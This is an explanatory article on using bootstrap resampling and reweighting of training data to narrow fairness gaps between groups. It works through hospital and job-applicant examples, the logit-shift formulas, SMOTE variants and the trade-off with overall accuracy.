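# Bootstrap resampling of training data as a fairness intervention, and why it can reduce overall accuracy

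## What are a bootstrap sample and a fairness gap?

To use bootstrap resampling as a fairness intervention, a developer redraws a classifier's training data at random, with replacement, so that groups and outcomes appear in chosen proportions. This often narrows the differences in how well the classifier serves different groups, but it can lower the share of correct predictions across the whole population.

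A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories. Suppose a hospital wants to phone patients after they go home but cannot call everyone, so staff train a classifier to flag those most likely to return as an emergency within thirty days. The hospital and its counts are imaginary, but Bhat, Reeves and Goldman-Mellor (2021) had a similar use in mind in *Equity-Directed Bootstrapping*. They built models of suicide risk from Californian hospital records, and a prediction of high risk might lead to a phone call after discharge.

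The training data is a table of past patients, one row each. Most columns hold what the hospital knew at discharge, such as age, length of stay and diagnostic codes. One column, the label, records what happened next: 1 if the patient came back, 0 if not. Training searches for the version of the model whose predictions are closest to the labels, on average over all the rows. The finished model turns a new patient's columns into a score between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability of return, and the staff call patients whose scores are above a threshold they choose. A patient who scores 0.35 gets a call if the threshold is 0.3 but not if it is 0.5. With a lower threshold, the staff call more of the patients who will return, but also more who would have been fine.

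### From measuring uncertainty to changing the data

Efron (1979), in *Bootstrap Methods*, introduced the bootstrap as a general way to measure uncertainty, not to train models or make them fairer. A researcher who computes a number from one sample, such as a median, may want to know how much it would have varied if chance had supplied a different sample. Collecting a thousand new samples is usually impractical, so Efron treated the existing sample as a stand-in for the population. The researcher draws *n* times from the sample's *n* rows, putting each row back after drawing it, so every row has a 1/*n* chance of being picked on each draw. The researcher computes the median of the drawn rows, then repeats the process many times. The spread of those medians estimates the uncertainty of the original one.

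Each redrawn dataset is a bootstrap sample. Because rows go back after each draw, some appear two or three times and others (about 37% of them, in a large dataset) never appear. On average each row appears once, so the make-up of the data also stays the same on average. In Efron's simplest example, a column of zeros and ones, the share of ones in a bootstrap sample varies from draw to draw but centres on the share in the original data. If 50 of the hospital's 1,000 records belong to a minority group, that group will stay scarce in an ordinary bootstrap sample, with about 50 records on average and between 36 and 64 in 95 samples out of 100.

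When Efron applied the bootstrap to a classification problem, he drew from each of the two classes separately, taking as many cases from each class as it originally had. The fairness intervention also draws with replacement, but the developer decides in advance how many rows each kind of patient will contribute. Bhat and colleagues, for instance, drew the same number from every combination of group and outcome. The hospital's minority group could go from 5% of the training rows to 50% without any new patients, because the same fifty people would appear many times.

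The purpose has also changed. Efron drew many samples to estimate how much a statistic varies from sample to sample, while the developer may draw only one and train a model on it. (Analysts still use the bootstrap in Efron's way on test data, to check whether a measured gap between groups is stable.) Resampling changes only the training data. Bhat and colleagues set their test records aside beforehand and did not resample them. The deployment population, the future patients the model will be used on, will also keep its real proportions.

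### The measures

Suppose the hospital tests its model on 1,000 patients from two groups, A and B, then waits thirty days to see who comes back.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 950 | 50 |
| Came back | 190 | 20 |
| Came back, and the model had flagged them | 152 | 10 |
| Did not come back | 760 | 30 |
| Did not come back, and the model had not flagged them | 684 | 27 |

A group is a set of people who share a characteristic that matters for fairness, such as race, sex or age band. A cell is everyone with the same group and outcome. The table has four cells, of 190, 760, 20 and 30 patients. A group's base rate is the percentage of its members with a positive outcome, which here means the patient came back. It is 20% in group A (190 of 950) and 40% in group B (20 of 50).

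Sensitivity is the share of actual positives that the model flags. In group A the model flagged 152 of the 190 patients who came back, or 80%. In group B it flagged 10 of 20, or 50%. Specificity is the share of actual negatives that the model leaves unflagged. It was 90% in both groups (684 of 760 in group A and 27 of 30 in group B).

The demographic parity gap is the difference between groups in the share predicted positive (here, flagged), regardless of actual outcomes. The model flagged 228 patients in group A (152 correctly, 76 incorrectly), which is 24%, and 13 in group B, which is 26%. The gap is only two points, even though half of group B's returning patients never got a call.

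*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) objects that a developer can satisfy demographic parity by choosing well in one group and badly in the other, as long as the same percentage of each group is selected. The paper also points out that demographic parity can rule out a perfect model. If 20% of patients in group A and 40% in group B return to the hospital, a model that flagged exactly those patients would have a gap of twenty percentage points.

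Their alternative, equalized odds, requires the prediction to be independent of group given the true outcome. For a yes-or-no prediction, this means equal sensitivity and equal specificity in every group. The hospital's model has equal specificity across groups, but its sensitivity differs by thirty points. Exact equality almost never happens in finite data, so Bhat and colleagues measured the violation by the range, the highest group's value minus the lowest, separately for sensitivity and specificity.

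Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy in the group where it does worst, not a difference between groups. Accuracy is the share of all predictions, flagged or unflagged, that are correct. The model is correct for 836 of 950 patients in group A (88%) and 37 of 50 in group B (74%), so its worst-group accuracy is 74%. Researchers who work on neural networks often use "group" for what this report calls a cell. By that definition, the hospital's worst-group accuracy is 50%, for the patients in group B who came back.

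*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa et al., 2019) describes an image model trained to tell blond from dark-haired celebrities, with gender as the group. The model was right on 94.8% of new images overall, but on only 41.1% for the combination of hair color and gender where it did worst. Blond men were the smallest combination, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

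A gap on any of these measures does not by itself prove that the model has treated a group unfairly. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even when a model predicts as well as the available information allows, on data that represent the population faithfully, its performance generally differs between groups because the groups differ. If most people in one group have risks close to the decision threshold, and most in another are either clearly safe or clearly in danger, even a very good model will make more mistakes in the first group. Only one of the patterns of difference analysed in the paper guaranteed matching sensitivity and specificity. In that pattern, the groups could differ in their base rates, but patients with the same outcome had to look alike whichever group they came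 from, and the model could not use group membership. A thirty-point gap in sensitivity is still worth the hospital's attention, but the hospital should find out what causes it before resampling the data.

### Overall accuracy is a weighted average

Overall accuracy is the share of correct predictions in the deployment population. To compute it, add up the correct predictions in each group and divide by the number of people. That is the same as averaging the group accuracies, with each group weighted by its share of the population:

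overall accuracy = (share of A × accuracy in A) + (share of B × accuracy in B)

For the hospital this gives 0.95 × 88% + 0.05 × 74% = 87.3%, which matches the direct count of 873 correct predictions in 1,000. If accuracy for group B rose to 88% and group A's stayed the same, the fourteen-point gap would close, but overall accuracy would rise by only 0.7 points, to 88.0%. If every prediction for group B were wrong, overall accuracy would still be 83.6%. With shares of 95% and 5%, a one-point change in group A's accuracy changes overall accuracy as much as a nineteen-point change in group B's.

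The same pattern appears in real data. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, tested a model that detects enlarged hearts on 22,281 chest X-rays. Its accuracy was 0.87 overall and 0.83 for Black patients, whose X-rays made up 1,164 of the images, or about 5%. Raising accuracy for Black patients to 0.87 would have increased overall accuracy by about a fifth of a percentage point.

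Accuracy within a group is also a weighted average, of sensitivity and specificity, with weights set by the base rate. In group B, it is 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 90% = 74%. In the X-ray results, the model's sensitivity was higher for Black patients than for the whole test set (0.60 against 0.47), so it missed a smaller share of their enlarged hearts. Its accuracy for them was still lower because its specificity was lower (0.89 against 0.94), and specificity gets most of the weight when most patients have normal hearts, as they do in every group.

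When the positive outcome is very rare, accuracy depends almost entirely on specificity. More than 99.9% of the records that Bhat and colleagues used belong to patients who did not die by suicide, so a model that never flagged anyone would be more than 99.9% accurate but would miss every patient who died by suicide.

Published average accuracies do not all weight groups the same way, which matters once resampling has changed the group proportions. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), for example, weights each group by its size in the training data. Those sizes reflect the deployment population only if the original training data resembled it, and the sizes after balanced resampling are no guide to that population.

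### Why training for the average can neglect a small group

Training weights groups by size in the same way. The loss measures how far a prediction is from its label, and training looks for the model with the lowest average loss. A group with 5% of the rows therefore gets 5% of the weight in that average. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) named the result "representation disparity", meaning high accuracy overall but low accuracy for a minority.

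A toy problem from Hashimoto and colleagues' paper shows how a larger group pulls the model toward itself. Users in one group sit at −1 on a line, users in the other sit at 1, and the model must give everyone the same number. Each user's loss is the squared distance between that number and their position. With equal groups, the best answer is 0 and everyone has a loss of 1. If 95% of users are at −1, the best answer becomes −0.9. The majority's loss falls to 0.01 and the minority's rises to 3.61, but the average drops from 1 to 0.19, a large improvement by the developer's standard of average loss. The effect is harsher with plain distance, because the best answer moves all the way to −1 as soon as the group at −1 is the larger one. Hashimoto and colleagues also worried that if badly served users leave, the next round of training data will contain even fewer of them.

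The hospital's model has the same problem if a sign that predicts return in group A predicts little in group B, and the model is too simple to treat the two groups differently. Modern neural networks are seldom too simple. They can fit every row of their training data, including those from the minority group, so one might expect them to avoid the problem.

Sagawa and colleagues trained a hair-colour model that classified 99.9% of the training images correctly even in its worst cell, but only 41.1% of new images in its worst cell. It had fitted the rare examples without learning enough from them to recognise others like them. When the researchers added a strong penalty that kept the network from fitting every image, it performed poorly on the rare examples even in training. Average accuracy on new images was 95.8%, but accuracy in the worst cell was 40.4% on the training images and 37.8% on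 new ones.

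## How is a balanced training set drawn?

A developer can give a small group more weight in training by changing the rows, in six steps.

1. Set aside the test data, keeping all the records of any one person on the same side of the split.
2. Sort the training rows into cells, one for each combination of group and outcome.
3. Choose a target size for each cell.
4. Draw rows at random from each cell, with replacement, until the cell reaches its target.
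5. Pool the drawn rows and train the model on them as usual.
6. Test the model on the untouched test data.

The developer has to split the data into training and test sets before resampling. Otherwise, copies of the same row can end up in both sets, and the model is tested on rows it was trained on. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, audited published uses of SMOTE, a resampling method that adds artificial rows to a scarce class. They estimated that 37% of these applications resampled the whole dataset before splitting it. Of the 110 applications that they read in full, 46 reported scores on resampled test data, which no longer had the natural mix of outcomes. All eight studies in their search that measured the effect of resampling before the split found that it inflated the results.

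Repeat records from one patient can cause the same leak without any redrawing. In the Californian hospital data, 9,736 patients who died by suicide accounted for 40,831 records, an average of more than four each. Bhat and colleagues treated every visit as an independent sample. They split each cell's rows in sequence, with 60% for training, 20% for testing and 20% for validation (choosing the model's settings). A split by rows can put one visit in the training data and another visit by the same patient in the test data. A model could then score well partly by recognising the patient's age, postcode and diagnoses. Splitting by patient prevents this.

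### Three choices of target

The third step requires the most judgement. Suppose the hospital's training data has the same make-up as its test data, with 1,000 rows split into cells of 190, 760, 20 and 30. The table shows how three common targets would change the data if the developer kept the total at 1,000.

| | A, came back | A, did not | B, came back | B, did not | Base rates, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
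| Original data | 190 | 760 | 20 | 30 | 20%, 40% |
| Equal group sizes | 100 | 400 | 200 | 300 | 20%, 40% |
| Independence sample | 200 | 750 | 10 | 40 | 21%, 21% |
| Cell-balanced sample | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 50%, 50% |

(The independence targets are really 199.5, 750.5, 10.5 and 39.5. The base rates come from those unrounded numbers.)

With equal group sizes, the developer enlarges or shrinks each group as a whole and leaves its mix of outcomes alone:

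cell target = (total rows ÷ number of groups) × (cell size ÷ group size)

Each group keeps its own base rate and, on average, its own relationship between the other columns and the outcome. The overall share of positives changes, rising from 21% to 30% in the hospital's case, because group B's patients return at a higher rate and the group now counts for more. This target corrects only for scarcity, so if clinicians have missed or under-recorded a group's positive outcomes, its base rate will be just as wrong in the larger sample.

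An independence sample keeps the group sizes and the overall share of positives, and removes the link between the two:

cell target = (group size × number of rows with that outcome) ÷ total rows

This target gives every group the same base rate. In the hospital's data, it cuts group B's returning patients from 20 to about 10, because group B had the higher base rate. A developer who wanted the model to catch more of those patients would lose about half of the examples. The target suits cases where the disadvantaged group has fewer recorded positives and a positive outcome is a benefit, such as a job. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a developer applies the same idea to a group with a higher base rate.

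In a cell-balanced sample every cell gets the same number of rows:

cell target = M

The developer chooses M freely. Resampling changes the group sizes and sets every group's base rate to 50%. The make-up of each cell stays the same on average. For example, the redrawn returning patients of group B have the same typical ages and diagnoses as the original twenty.

### Ten job applicants

The independence sample comes from Kamiran and Calders (2012), *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*. Their example has ten job applicants, five men and five women. Four of the men and two of the women succeeded, so the success rate is 80% for men, 40% for women and 60% overall.

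If sex and success were unrelated, the share of successful women would be the share of women times the share of successes, 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%, or three women in ten. The data has only two. Kamiran and Calders therefore give each successful woman a weight of 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5. In general:

weight = (group size × number of rows with that outcome) ÷ (total rows × cell size)

Each cell is a combination of group and outcome, and its weight is its expected share of the rows divided by its observed share. The expected share is the share the cell would have if group and outcome were independent, so a weight above 1 means that the cell has fewer rows than it would have under independence.

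| | Applicants | Expected number | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women who succeeded | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Women who did not | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Men who succeeded | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Men who did not | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Multiplying the number of applicants by the weight gives three successes and two failures for each sex. The success rate is now 60% for both, and six of the ten weighted applicants still succeed. The one unsuccessful man, a university graduate born abroad who applied for a healthcare job, now has a fifth of the total weight, so anything unusual about him counts twice. Any method that relies on a very small cell has this risk.

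For learning algorithms that cannot use weights, Kamiran and Calders resample each cell to the size expected if group and label were independent. Their second example has 40 people, 20 in a "deprived" community and 20 in a "favoured" one, with 20 positive and 20 negative labels. The deprived community has 8 positives and 12 negatives, and the favoured community has 12 positives and 8 negatives. The expected size of each cell is 20 × 20 ÷ 40 = 10 people, so two cells grow from 8 to 10 and two shrink from 12 to 10. The independence sample is also cell-balanced here only because the two communities are the same size and the two labels are equally common.

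They propose two ways to draw the rows. In uniform sampling, every row in a cell has the same chance of being picked on every draw. Because the draws are made with replacement, more rows are left out than necessary. When a developer draws 10 times from a cell of 8, about two of the eight rows are left out on average, even though the cell is growing. Ten draws from a cell of 12 leave out about five rows on average, when only two had to go. Among the job applicants, three draws from the two successful women will pick the same woman every time in one dataset out of four.

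Preferential sampling uses a score to choose which rows to repeat or drop. The developer first trains a preliminary model, the ranker, to estimate each training row's probability of being positive. The method starts with the rows nearest the decision boundary, the dividing line between a positive and a negative prediction, because Kamiran and Calders reasoned that discrimination is most likely to have affected these borderline cases. To shrink a cell, it removes the rows closest to the boundary. To enlarge one, it copies the closest row, moves both to the back of the queue, and continues until the cell is big enough.

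The article's ranker scores for the ten applicants show how this works. The successful women scored 76% and 93%, so the method copies the woman at 76%. Of the unsuccessful women (2%, 2% and 40%), it drops the one at 40%. It drops the successful man with the lowest score, 69%, and copies the only unsuccessful man, who scored 30%. These four changes give three successes and two failures for each sex, the same counts as the weights.

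Preferential sampling discards no more rows than necessary and gives the same result each time for a given ranker. But it changes the makeup of each cell. The deprived group's remaining negatives are the clear-cut ones, and its positives include extra copies of the doubtful ones. The result also depends on the ranker, which learned from the data the developer is trying to correct. The R package *fairmodels* (Wiśniewski and Biecek, 2021) includes both kinds of sampling but does not train a ranker, so the user has to choose one and supply its scores.

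### Repeating rows or weighting them

Uniform resampling and reweighting give training the same objective on average. Take a cell of *n* rows and draw from it M times with replacement. Each draw picks any given row with probability 1/*n*, so the row appears M/*n* times on average. Training adds up the loss over all the drawn rows, so the row's loss enters the total M/*n* times on average. A developer could instead keep each row once and multiply its loss by M/*n*:

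expected total loss = sum, over all cells, of (M/*n*) × (total loss of the cell's *n* rows)

Bhat and colleagues derived this result for logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the columns into a probability, and noted that it extends to other models that minimise a total loss, such as neural networks. The result also gives Kamiran and Calders's weights. The independence target for the successful women is 3 and their cell has 2 rows, so their weight, M/*n*, is 1.5. In the hospital's cell-balanced sample, the weights are 1.32 and 0.33 for group A's two cells, and 12.5 and 8.3 for group B's.

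Neither version adds information, however often a row counts. Bhat and colleagues drew 500,000 rows from each of eight cells, for a training set of 4 million. Their smallest positive cell, visits by Asian patients who died by suicide, had about 800 training rows, so each one appeared about 625 times. They excluded Native American patients, who had the highest rate of suicide records in the data, because the group's 275 positive records were too few to support predictions about new patients.

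The two methods differ in practice because the equality holds only on average over all possible draws, and a developer trains on just one. In the hospital's cell-balanced sample, 250 draws from the 760 patients in group A who did not come back would leave out about 72% of them. Reweighting would use all 760, each at a third of full weight. Drawing more rows leaves out fewer patients. So does drawing without replacement from large cells, which Bhat and colleagues allow when a cell has at least M rows.

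For very large datasets, the choice between weighting and resampling usually depends on computation. The weighted version of the suicide model would have had to sum over about 27 million training rows each time it computed the total loss, while the resampled version needed 4 million. Bhat and colleagues gave this as their reason for not using the weighted loss. They had also tried keeping every negative record and repeating the positives to match, ignoring race. That training set was about 26 times as large as one with a million rows of each outcome, and training took much longer without improving the results much. For a small dataset, weighting takes less computation. If the hospital raised every cell to 760 rows, it would train on 3,040 rows, but with weights it would still train on 1,000.

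Some learning algorithms don't accept weights. A basic nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new case by looking up the most similar old ones, has no training loss to weight, but it can count a repeated row as two neighbours. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) compares Kamiran and Calders's weights, which it calls "Deterministic Reweighting", with weights found by a search. It considers only classifiers that accept weights.

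Resampling and reweighting also differ more subtly under stochastic gradient descent, which trains neural networks and many other models by adjusting them a little after each row or small batch of rows. An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, showed that the two give the same adjustment on average, but that the adjustments can vary much more under reweighting.

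In one toy problem, the model is a single number. Rows from group 1 pull it toward −1 whenever it is below zero, and rows from group 2 pull it toward 1 whenever it is above zero. The better answer is 1 because group 2 makes up 60% of the population. However, only 10% of the data comes from group 2. Reweighting compensates by making each adjustment from a group 2 row six times as large (0.6 ÷ 0.1).

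Suppose the model starts at 1.1 and the learning rate, which scales every adjustment, is 0.5. An unweighted group 2 row would move the model halfway back to 1. A row with a weight of 6 moves it three times the full distance, so it overshoots to 0.8. The next four group 2 rows move it to 1.4, 0.2, 2.6 and −2.2. Group 2 rows have no effect below zero, so the model then settles at −1, the wrong answer. With resampling, group 2 rows arrive more often but at normal strength, and the model stays near 1. By An and colleagues' stability condition, reweighting is stable around the right answer in this example only for learning rates up to one third, while resampling is stable for rates up to 2.

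An and colleagues were restoring a population's true proportions, whereas a cell-balanced sample usually departs from them. But the arithmetic is the same, and the hospital's cell-balanced weights differ by a factor of 38. A low enough learning rate would keep the toy problem stable, but the developer would have to know to choose one. People who train neural networks often avoid the issue by drawing a balanced batch at each step instead of building a balanced dataset.

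### From rare outcomes to small groups

Researchers resampled data to handle rare outcomes well before they used resampling for fairness. Intharah and colleagues describe the mammography data used in the original SMOTE paper of 2002. A decision tree was about 97% accurate on it, but always predicting the common class would have been 97.68% accurate. Repeating the rare cases, or leaving out some of the common ones, raises the training error rate of a model that ignores the rare class.

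Balancing the outcomes alone can widen the gap between groups. *Bias in Machine Learning Software* (Chakraborty, Majumder and Menzies, 2021) showed this on US census records, where the task is to predict whether someone earns over $50,000. High earners make up 24% of the records. Women account for 14% of the high earners and 40% of the rest, so about 10% of the women and 31% of the men are high earners. If a developer repeats high earners until they make up half of the data, the shares of high earners rise to about 26% of women and 59% of men, and the gap grows from 21 percentage points to 33.

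Chakraborty and colleagues applied four class-balancing techniques and trained a logistic regression after each. Balancing widened the demographic parity gap from 0.21 to between 0.33 and 0.37, and the gap in sensitivity from 0.24 to between 0.34 and 0.37. However, one of their four bias measures, an average of two error-rate gaps, improved under three of the techniques.

Kamiran and Calders had already included group membership in the calculation. Their article, submitted in November 2010, extended three earlier papers, one of which had introduced reweighing. They were concerned with biased labels. In one of their scenarios, an employment bureau's past clients favoured white men for senior posts, and a model trained on the bureau's records would learn the same preference. They wanted predictions to be unrelated to group, a criterion called demographic parity. They kept the overall share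 of positives fixed because jobs, loans and university places are limited, and they preferred models that used group membership in training but not in prediction. These choices lead to the independence sample, in which group and label are statistically independent.

Bhat and colleagues started with the problem of rare outcomes. They first built a "blind" training set that ignored race, drawing a million positive rows with replacement from about 24,500 and a million negative rows without replacement from about 27 million. The resulting models treated the groups very differently. The researchers then described unfairness between groups as a further kind of imbalance and balanced both at once, producing the equity-directed bootstrap. Their goal was equalized odds, and their models kept race among the predictors. The cell-balanced sample suits that goal better than Kamiran and Calders's target,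 the independence sample. That sample keeps the overall share of positives, so almost all of the training rows would still have been negative.

### New rows instead of copies

A flexible model may memorise twenty patients if their rows are repeated many times. SMOTE creates new rows instead of exact copies. It takes a row from the scarce class, picks one of its nearest neighbours in the same class, and adds an artificial row at a random point on the line between them.

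Chakraborty and colleagues adapted this for fairness in Fair-SMOTE, which adds artificial rows to each smaller cell until it is as large as the largest. For each new row, the algorithm picks an existing row at random, finds its two nearest neighbours in the same cell, and combines the values of all three. In the hospital's data, the three smaller cells would each grow to 760 rows. Of the 760 returning patients in group B, 740 would be artificial, generated from the 20 real ones.

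Fair-SMOTE also deletes rows. The developer trains a logistic regression, changes each person's recorded sex or race, and removes the row if the prediction changes. This removed between 3% and 19% of rows in the datasets tested.

Later work has questioned whether the cells should be equal. Cohen-Inger, Rozenblatt and colleagues (2024), in *FairUS*, added artificial rows in stages to COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants that researchers use to predict reoffending. The first additions brought the model closer to equalized odds, but further additions moved it away. Their method, FairUS, generates rows with a neural network and searches for how many to add for each outcome, judging each trial by both equalized odds and accuracy. On average it needed less than a third as much artificial data as the methods they compared it with. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) reports that drawing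 the groups in equal numbers did not necessarily produce fairer models than drawing rows uniformly.

Intharah and colleagues consider it unsettled whether oversampling helps or harms fairness between demographic groups. Their search of the medical literature found only five studies that compared group disparities with and without oversampling. Four reported smaller disparities with oversampling, and one had mixed results.

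Artificial rows also carry a privacy risk, which is easy to overlook because they look anonymous. In plain SMOTE, every new row lies on a straight line between two real ones. Intharah and colleagues describe an attack that needs only the released data and the knowledge that SMOTE produced it. Wherever three rows fall on one line, the middle one must be artificial, and an attacker can use this to work out which rows are real. In a hospital's training set, those would be the records of underrepresented patients, so the hospital should guard a SMOTE training set as carefully as the original records.

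## Why does balancing the training data narrow the gap between groups?

Repeating rows adds no information, so resampling can only work by changing proportions. When it changes a group's share of positives, a model trained on the new data scores everyone in that group higher or lower. The size of the shift follows from Bayes' rule and is simplest to express in odds.

### Odds and logits

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. A 20% risk has odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25, a 40% risk has odds of 0.67, and a 50% risk has odds of 1. The logit, or log-odds, is the natural logarithm of the odds:

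logit(p) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

The logit of 20% is −1.39, the logit of 40% is −0.41 and the logit of 50% is 0. Multiplying the odds by a given factor always adds the same number to the logit. Doubling them, for example, adds 0.69 whether the starting risk was 1% or 60%. Logistic regression calculates a patient's logit as a weighted sum of the columns. The sum includes a constant (the intercept) and a coefficient for the patient's group.

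### How the drawing rates change the odds

Take 100 patients from one group who are identical in every other column, and suppose that 30 of them came back to the hospital. Their odds of returning are 30 ÷ 70, or 0.43. The developer now redraws the group's positives at a rate s1 and its negatives at a rate s0, where a rate is the average number of copies per original row. The new data will contain about 30 × s1 of these patients who returned and 70 × s0 who did not. The odds have become (30 ÷ 70) × (s1 ÷ s0), and the same would be true for any other starting numbers:

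odds in the resampled data = true odds × (s1 ÷ s0)

logit in the resampled data = true logit + ln(s1 ÷ s0)

Balancing multiplies the odds by the same factor for everyone in a group, whatever their risk, because the draws within a cell ignore the other columns. In the hospital's cell-balanced sample, the rates equal the cell weights, so the factor is 4 in group A (1.32 ÷ 0.33) and 1.5 in group B (12.5 ÷ 8.3). A patient with a true risk of 30% would score 63% in group A and 39% in group B.

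Bayes' rule shows where those multipliers come from. In its odds form:

true odds for a patient = odds of the group's base rate × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how much more common the patient's other characteristics are among the group's positives than among its negatives. Random draws within a cell leave it alone, so resampling changes only the base rate. With a new base rate of 50% in a cell-balanced sample, and of the overall base rate in an independence sample, the shifts in the logit are:

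cell-balanced sample: −logit(group base rate)

independence sample: logit(overall base rate) − logit(group base rate)

For the hospital, where the overall base rate is 21%, they come to:

| Shift in the logit | Group A (base rate 20%) | Group B (base rate 40%) | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal group sizes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independence sample | +0.06 | −0.92 | 0.98 |
| Cell-balanced sample | +1.39 | +0.41 | 0.98 |

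The independence sample raises scores for the group with the low base rate and lowers them for the group with the high base rate. The cell-balanced sample raises scores for both groups, because both base rates are below 50%, but it raises them more for the group with the lower rate. Both samples shift the groups' scores relative to each other by 0.98. The cell-balanced sample also adds 1.33 to every score, which a developer can cancel by raising the threshold. Equalizing only the group sizes doesn't shift the scores, because it draws each group's positives and negatives at the same rate.

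Ionescu and colleagues give the same formula for Kamiran and Calders's weights and point out that the smaller group usually has to shift more to match the overall base rate, because the larger group dominates that rate. In their simulations, the group with the higher base rate shifted by −0.26 when it made up a fifth of the data, by −0.16 to −0.18 when the groups were equal in size, and by −0.07 when it made up four fifths.

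### From equal base rates to equal error rates

A simpler example shows how the shift can close a gap. The base rates are again 20% in group A and 40% in group B, but the model uses only one feature besides group: whether the patient lives alone. In both groups, 60% of patients who return live alone, compared with 20% of those who don't return. Living alone therefore multiplies a patient's odds of returning by 3, and living with someone halves them.

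| Score | A, original data | B, original data | A, cell-balanced | B, cell-balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives alone | 43% | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| Lives with someone | 11% | 25% | 33% | 33% |

With a threshold of 0.5, the model trained on the original data flags nobody in group A and everyone who lives alone in group B. Its sensitivity is 0% in group A and 60% in group B, and its specificity is 100% in group A and 80% in group B. After balancing, the model flags everyone who lives alone in either group. Sensitivity is then 60% and specificity 80% in both groups, so the model satisfies equalized odds exactly, but group A now has false alarms.

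The gap closes completely because patients with the same outcome look alike in the two groups. Pfohl and colleagues found that a model that ignores group has equal error rates in this case. Balancing the cells makes the model ignore group here, even though group is still one of its inputs.

At the first hospital, however, group B had the higher base rate but the lower sensitivity, 50% against 80%. The shift lowers group B's scores relative to group A's, so by itself it would widen that gap. Resampling could still help group B, because the extra weight on its rows might make the model fit its patients better. A developer who sees a gap in sensitivity should therefore compare the base rates first. The shift helps the group with the lower sensitivity if that group also has the lower base rate.

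### Two arguments from the suicide study

Bhat and colleagues explained the effect of their equity-directed bootstrap for two kinds of model, one of which is naive Bayes. This classifier multiplies separate pieces of evidence as if they were independent given the outcome. The evidence from group membership is the group's share of the positives divided by its share of the negatives. In the hospital's original data, group B accounts for 9.5% of the patients who returned and 3.8% of those who did not, so membership in group B multiplies the odds of returning by 2.5. In a cell-balanced sample with two groups, each group makes up half of the positives and half of the negatives, so membership multiplies the odds by 1 and no longer affects the prediction.

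For logistic regression, the argument starts with a model whose only input is group membership. This model reproduces each group's base rate in the training data, so when all the base rates are 50%, all the group coefficients must be equal.

Adding other columns complicates this. If a fitted logistic regression has a coefficient for each group and no penalty on the coefficients, its average prediction within each group equals that group's share of positives in the training data. In a cell-balanced sample, that share is one half for every group. If the other columns also have the same distribution in every group, a group with a larger coefficient than another would have a larger average prediction, but both averages must be one half. So the coefficients must again be equal.

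### Checking the formula on the Californian records

The suicide model's published coefficients allow a test of the formula. There were 133 suicide deaths per 100,000 records among White patients and 41 among Hispanic patients. At rates this low, the odds nearly equal the rates, so cell-balancing should shrink the difference between the two groups' coefficients by ln(133 ÷ 41), or about 1.18.

Bhat and colleagues published the coefficients of two models, one trained on the blind sample and one on the cell-balanced sample. The blind sample is a fair baseline because it drew positives at one rate and negatives at another, with the same two rates for every group, which shifted all the groups together and preserved the differences between them. From the blind model to the balanced one, the White coefficient went from 0.12 to −0.26 and the Hispanic coefficient from −1.02 to −0.25, so the difference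 between them fell from 1.14 to −0.01.

| Group compared with White patients | Deaths per 100,000 records | Predicted change | Difference before | Difference after | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 41 | 1.18 | 1.14 | −0.01 | 1.15 |
| Black | 39 | 1.23 | 1.18 | 0.05 | 1.13 |
| Asian | 52 | 0.94 | 0.81 | −0.04 | 0.85 |

The prediction is slightly too large each time, by 0.03 to 0.10. An exact match would be surprising, because the two models were trained on separate random draws and their other coefficients could also change. The blind model gave a White patient about three times the odds of a Hispanic patient whose other columns were identical, while the cell-balanced model gave them nearly the same odds. The groups' sensitivities and specificities also moved much closer together on the test records.

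### The same decisions from a separate threshold for each group

Adding a constant to a group's logits has the same effect on decisions as lowering that group's threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a model trained on a cell-balanced sample flags a patient when the resampled odds are above 1, which happens when the patient's true risk is above their own group's base rate. The first hospital would flag patients in group A with a risk above 20% and patients in group B with a risk above 40%. With the Californian base rates, the thresholds would be 133 per 100,000 for White patients and 41 per 100,000 for Hispanic patients.

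Bhat and colleagues proved that in logistic regression, any change to a group's intercept can be replaced by a change to its threshold without altering the decision for any possible patient. A developer could therefore keep the blind model and apply a separate threshold to each group without retraining, which makes group thresholds an obvious alternative to resampling.

The equivalence also limits what the shift can do. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that multiplying everyone's odds by the same factor preserves the ranking of patients by risk. Within a group, the shift therefore only trades specificity for sensitivity, or the reverse, and does not make the model better at telling positives from negatives. Retraining can do more or less than this because it may also change the other coefficients.

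The argument also runs backwards, from the thresholds a developer wants to the sample that would produce them. In 2001 Elkan published a rule for how many negatives to keep so that one threshold does the work of another, and *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Learning in Neural Networks for Misclassification Cost Problems* (2021) extended it to subgroups. To make a threshold of T′ in the resampled data correspond to a threshold of T in the original data, the developer multiplies the number of negatives by:

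(T ÷ (1 − T)) × ((1 − T′) ÷ T′)

Suppose the hospital wants a threshold of 0.5 to act like a threshold of 20% in group A and 40% in group B. It multiplies the number of negatives by 0.25 in group A, from 760 to 190, and by 0.67 in group B, from 30 to 20. Each group then has equal numbers of positives and negatives.

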